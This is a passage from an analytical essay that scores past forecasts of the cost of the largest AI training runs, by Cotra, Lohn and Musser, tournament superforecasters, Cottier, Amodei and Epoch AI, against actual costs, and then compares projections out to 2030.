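Her short-term predictions did worse. She thought it "quite likely" that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. The first known run to come close to $80 million was GPT-4's, which finished in August 2022 and would have cost $79 million at cloud prices. A company could have spent $80 million by the end of 2021 training a model it didn't release, so outsiders can't rule out that she was right.

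Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the report, calls Cotra "pretty close" on willingness to spend. That description fits her figure for 2025 better than her growth rate afterward. She forecast that spending would then double every two years, or grow 41% a year, but every recent measurement shows training costs at least doubling annually.

### A trend that had to break

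In January 2022, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked in *AI and Compute* how long the growth that OpenAI had measured in 2018 could last. They extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and priced the resulting compute at Google Cloud's rates, as if the chips always ran at full speed.

On that trend, the largest run at the end of 2021 would have taken 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $450 million. By May 2023 a run would have cost more than the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 more than the GDP of the United States. Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass American GDP by May 2027, only 11 months later.

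Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend of training compute doubling every 3.4 months would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had. They were right, as training compute has since grown about 5× a year, compared with 11.5× under the old trend. If that trend had continued, a training run at the end of 2025 would have used 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP, about 3,000 times as much as Grok 4's.

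The $450 million figure was not a good estimate of actual costs in 2021. In a January 2023 report for Epoch AI, Cottier was 70% confident that the most expensive training run of that year cost less than a tenth of that amount. Lohn and Musser told him that they chose the figure mainly to show that the growth couldn't last.

They also drew a stronger conclusion, which has held up less well. They expected progress to depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in computing, partly because large models were becoming hard to spread across many chips. As an extreme case, they described a model that would need 83,000 GPUs for a year. OpenAI has since trained Astra on more than 100,000 much faster GPUs. A forecaster can show that a growth rate is impossible to sustain without knowing what the next rate will be, and fivefold growth was still enormous.

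### What the superforecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. One question asked how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, with a range of $10 million to $70 million. Hadshar calculates that they expected the cost to double every 8.4 years after that, which implies about $300 million in 2050. GPT-4.5, most of whose cost falls in 2024, used about $390 million of computing, based on the middle of the ranges Epoch AI assumes. The median was therefore about a tenth of the estimated cost, which passed the superforecasters' implied figure for 2050 about 25 years early.

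The $35 million forecast was already too low when the tournament closed. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, at an amortized cost of $40 million, but didn't announce it until March 2023. The most expensive publicly known model at the time was Minerva, a mathematical language model from Google, which Cottier later estimated had cost $3.3 million. Forecasters were therefore predicting growth from a starting point roughly 12 times too low.

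Forecasters who gave lower figures made the error worse by multiplying current costs by a modest factor. One team wrote that costs had been stuck at about $10 million for years. Others expected companies to cut budgets, or a shortage of training text to keep models small. Forecasters who gave higher figures started from company budgets and the cost of past megaprojects, as Cotra had, and came closer to actual costs.

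The Forecasting Research Institute found the same bias elsewhere in the tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions with known answers, though it doesn't discuss the training-cost question. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of trends.

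Extrapolation would have done only slightly better on training cost. Extending Cottier's main trend from Minerva gives about $60 million at the start of 2025, less than a sixth of GPT-4.5's cost. The growth rate was reasonable, but the starting point was still too low.

### How the sample slowed Cottier's trend

Cottier's report gives two growth rates for training cost, which imply very different future costs. Cost here means the final training run's share of the chips' purchase price, excluding electricity, servers and networking. Across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, it grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude (OOM), or 3.1×, a year. Across 25 "large-scale" systems released since late 2015, it grew by only 0.2 OOM, or 1.6×, a year.

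These trends can't both continue for long. If they held until 2030, the average system would cost $500 million, about six times as much as a large-scale system at $80 million.

Cottier saw the contradiction and traced it mainly to the choice of systems. A system counted as large-scale if it used far more compute than was typical at the time. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs from 2017, met that criterion. AlphaGo Zero cost an estimated $1.5 million, about 5,000 times the average trend for its date. No system cost more until Megatron-Turing NLG four years later, at $2.1 million, followed by PaLM at $3.2 million. A line drawn from AlphaGo Zero to PaLM rises by only 18% a year. Extreme values near the start of the period raised that end of the fitted line and flattened its slope.

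He also refitted the trend for all systems over different periods, using average GPU prices:

| Systems published | Number | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2022 | 124 | 0.51 OOM (3.2×) | 0.45 to 0.57 OOM |
| September 2015 to 2022 | 101 | 0.44 OOM (2.8×) | 0.27 to 0.61 OOM |
| October 20, 2017 to 2022 | 83 | 0.58 OOM (3.8×) | 0.35 to 0.80 OOM |

The last period begins just after the final AlphaGo system. Starting there instead of in 2015 raises the growth rate from 2.8× to 3.8× a year, although the intervals overlap so much that chance could explain part of the difference. The tournament team that thought costs had stalled made the same mistake informally, reasoning that PaLM had cost about as much as AlphaZero, another unusually expensive game-playing system from 2017.

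Cottier and colleagues found in 2024 that costs grew 2.4× a year, or 0.38 OOM, which lies between the two earlier trends. Their top-ten sample includes less extreme systems alongside the early Go programs, and its later years add the expensive GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Either change would make the trend steeper. The difference greatly affects forecasts, because over four years costs grow 6× at the large-scale rate and 33× at 2.4× a year.

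### Cottier's own forecast

Cottier didn't rely on either trend alone. He forecast a training run costing $380 million at the start of 2025, six times what his data implied, with a 90% confidence interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. He had raised his cost estimates because other people's were higher. Estimates for PaLM ranged from $9 million to $23 million.

For the years after 2025, he combined his two trends into a rate of 0.39 OOM a year, then halved it to 0.2 because Cotra's slower path and Lohn and Musser's argument persuaded him that spending growth would slow. At that rate, the cost of the most expensive run would pass $233 billion, then 1% of American GDP, in 2040 (90% CI 2033 to 2062). Extrapolating from Minerva at 0.49 OOM a year gave 2032.

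Cottier's forecast of $380 million was very accurate. It was in 2020 dollars, so it equals about $470 million in 2025 dollars, which is between the training costs of GPT-4.5 ($390 million) and Grok 4 ($490 million). Some of this accuracy was luck, since the top of his interval was 27 times the bottom, and he started from hardware prices while the outcomes are in cloud prices.

His cut to the growth rate has looked less accurate so far. He started from 0.39 OOM a year, and he and his colleagues measured almost exactly that rate a year later. If the cost grew 2.4× a year from $380 million in 2025, it would reach $233 billion in 2032, eight years before the date he forecast. However, he did expect growth to exceed 0.3 OOM a year at some point, for perhaps two to five years, so fast growth now doesn't rule out a slower average up to 2040.

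### A billion by 2027, or ten billion

The 2024 study starts from GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million in March 2023. If costs grow 2.4× a year, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Uncertainty in the growth rate alone gives a range of roughly $560 million to $2.3 billion.

With less than a month left before the projection's date, the known record is about half the projected cost. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it cost more than the roughly $310 million the trend implied. The known record has fallen behind the trend because no one has since published an estimate for a more expensive run. If Astra's run lasted three months, it cost about $1 billion and the projection was nearly exact. If it lasted less than six weeks, the projection was too high by a factor of two. Three months seems more likely, because OpenAI called the run its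 largest so far.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected faster growth. According to Cottier and colleagues, he said in 2024 that developers were likely to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, and he predicted "up to ten billion-dollar training runs in the next two years". This is usually read to mean that single runs would cost as much as $10 billion, though it could also mean ten runs at $1 billion each.

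Neither prediction can be scored properly, because it is unclear what Amodei counted as the cost of a run. GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion if every assumption were set at the top of its range, so he may have been right about 2024. A $10 billion final run by 2026 looks much too high, since 100,000 Blackwell chips would have to run for two and a half years to use $10 billion of computing. But if he meant the price of the hardware, he was much closer. Buying 100,000 H100s with their servers and networking costs about $6 billion, and Blackwell chips cost more.

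Company budgets grew as fast as he suggested, as OpenAI's $50 billion budget for 2026 shows, but much of that money pays for serving customers or running experiments. Transformer quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as saying that a developer wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before committing to a large run. This helps explain why spending on single runs has lagged behind total spending.

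| Forecast | What it counts | Known outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020: $1 billion in 2025 | Final run at rental prices, released or not | $490 million (Grok 4) | About twice too high |
| Cotra, 2020: $80 million by the end of 2021 | Same | $79 million in August 2022 (GPT-4) | Probably early, but a secret run is possible |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022: growth slows by early 2025 | Compute of the largest runs | 11.5× a year fell to about 5× | Right |
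| Superforecasters, 2022: $35 million by the end of 2024 | Computing for the largest experiment | $390 million (GPT-4.5, cloud price) | Too low by a factor of ten |
| Cottier, 2023: $380 million at the start of 2025 | Final run, from hardware prices adjusted upward | $390 million to $490 million (cloud price) | Very close |
| Amodei, 2024: close to $1 billion in 2024 | Unclear | $390 million, possibly up to $1.2 billion | Can't be scored |
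| Amodei, 2024: up to $10 billion within two years | Unclear | No known final run near this | Can't be scored |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024: $1 billion by the start of 2027 | Amortized hardware and energy, announced models | $490 million, perhaps $1 billion for Astra | Within a factor of two, probably closer |

### Wrong about spending, or about prices?

A forecaster can misjudge how much a developer will spend, how much computing a dollar will buy, or both. The forecasts by Cotra, the superforecasters, and Lohn and Musser include enough assumptions to separate the two errors. Each number below is the forecast divided by the outcome, not adjusted for inflation, so 1.0 is a perfect forecast.

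| Forecast and outcome | Dollars | FLOP per dollar | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's run for 2025 and Grok 4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Superforecasters' run for 2024 and GPT-4.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Lohn and Musser's "GPT-4" and the real GPT-4 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Lohn and Musser's 83,000-GPU run and Grok 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Cotra's errors in forecasting spending and price-performance canceled out. In 2020 she expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, so her billion-dollar run would have used 4 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. Someone who checked only the FLOP would think she had forecast both well. In 2022 she raised her price-performance figure to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, because newer chips were better, large companies paid less than the rental price, and utilization had improved. At that figure, a billion-dollar run would have used nearly eight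 times Grok 4's compute.

The superforecasters' error was almost entirely in their forecast of spending. Hadshar converts their forecast of computing prices into 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2024, which matches an H100 rented at $2 an hour and running at 40% utilization. The match is partly a coincidence, because the question was about a chip's retail price, not its rental price. By 2023, an Epoch AI estimate of hardware price-performance was already above the superforecasters' range. On one team, five of the eight forecasters had used outdated data and predicted that computing would be more expensive than it already was.

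Lohn and Musser defined GPT-4 as a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters and estimated that training it would take 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $200 million. The real GPT-4 took about half as much compute, and each dollar bought 1.3 times as much compute as they had assumed. Their projected 83,000-GPU run would use about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP and would cost over $2 billion at 2021 prices. Grok 4 used slightly more compute and cost a quarter as much. Even when the compute estimate is accurate, price errors are small after a year but can reach a factor of five after four years.

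Cotra's largest error was in her forecast of algorithmic progress, not of dollars or FLOP. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, while Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate of 200% from later data. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at her rate and 243-fold at the later one. Her date for transformative AI was therefore probably far too late, although her forecast of the largest run's compute was nearly right.

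### Forecasts still open

The next table extends five paths to 2030. The last one starts from Grok 4 and uses the growth rate on Epoch AI's dashboard in November 2026. The paths use dollars from different years, which matters little at this scale.

| Path for the costliest final run | Start of 2027 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020: doubling every two years from $1 billion in 2025 | $2 billion | $6 billion |
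| Cottier, 2023: plain extrapolation from Minerva | $0.5 billion | $15 billion |
| Cottier, 2023: adjusted forecast | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024: 2.4× a year from GPT-4 | $1.1 billion | $15 billion |
| Epoch AI's 2026 rate: 3.5× a year from Grok 4 | $3.2 billion | $140 billion |

The 2027 figures differ by a factor of 6 and the 2030 figures by a factor of more than 30. Even knowing Astra's exact cost would not show which path is best. A cost of $1 billion would fit both the adjusted forecast and the 2024 study, which differ by nearly a factor of four by 2030. It would count against the 3.5× path, at least as a description of single runs. That rate would have required a $3.2 billion run by now, and such a run is possible only if a developer has kept it secret or Astra trained for most of a year.

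Forecasts of hardware prices are much higher because they count the whole cluster. In April 2024, Fortune published an Epoch AI projection with a median of $140 billion by 2030. That is 175 times the $800 million purchase price of GPT-4's hardware, so the projection presumably refers to purchase prices too. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called it "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, predicts that a single cluster will cost over $1 trillion by the end of the decade. It starts from $500 million for GPT-4's cluster, so the implied growth is about 2.6× a year, close to the measured rate for acquisition costs. It correctly predicted clusters worth billions by 2024.

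Epoch AI's 2025 scenarios for the largest cluster in 2030 are the most useful of these three forecasts because they include a range. The median is $200 billion. In the aggressive scenario, the cluster would cost a trillion dollars, about as much as the whole industry was spending each year in 2026.

Other forecasts are of compute, so converting them to dollars requires assuming a price. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 if developers invested hundreds of billions of dollars. If H100s cost $2 an hour and the amount of compute a dollar buys keeps growing 49% a year, such a run would cost about $57 billion in 2030. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, projects that a leading company will use more than 20 times as much compute for training runs in 2027 as in 2024. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, by Epoch AI's estimate.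 Using 20 times as much compute in 2027 would cost about $3 billion, assuming the same growth in compute per dollar.

These forecasts can be checked in 2030 only if forecasters specify now which costs they include, which year's dollars they use, whether unreleased models count, and whose estimate will be used if the developer discloses nothing.
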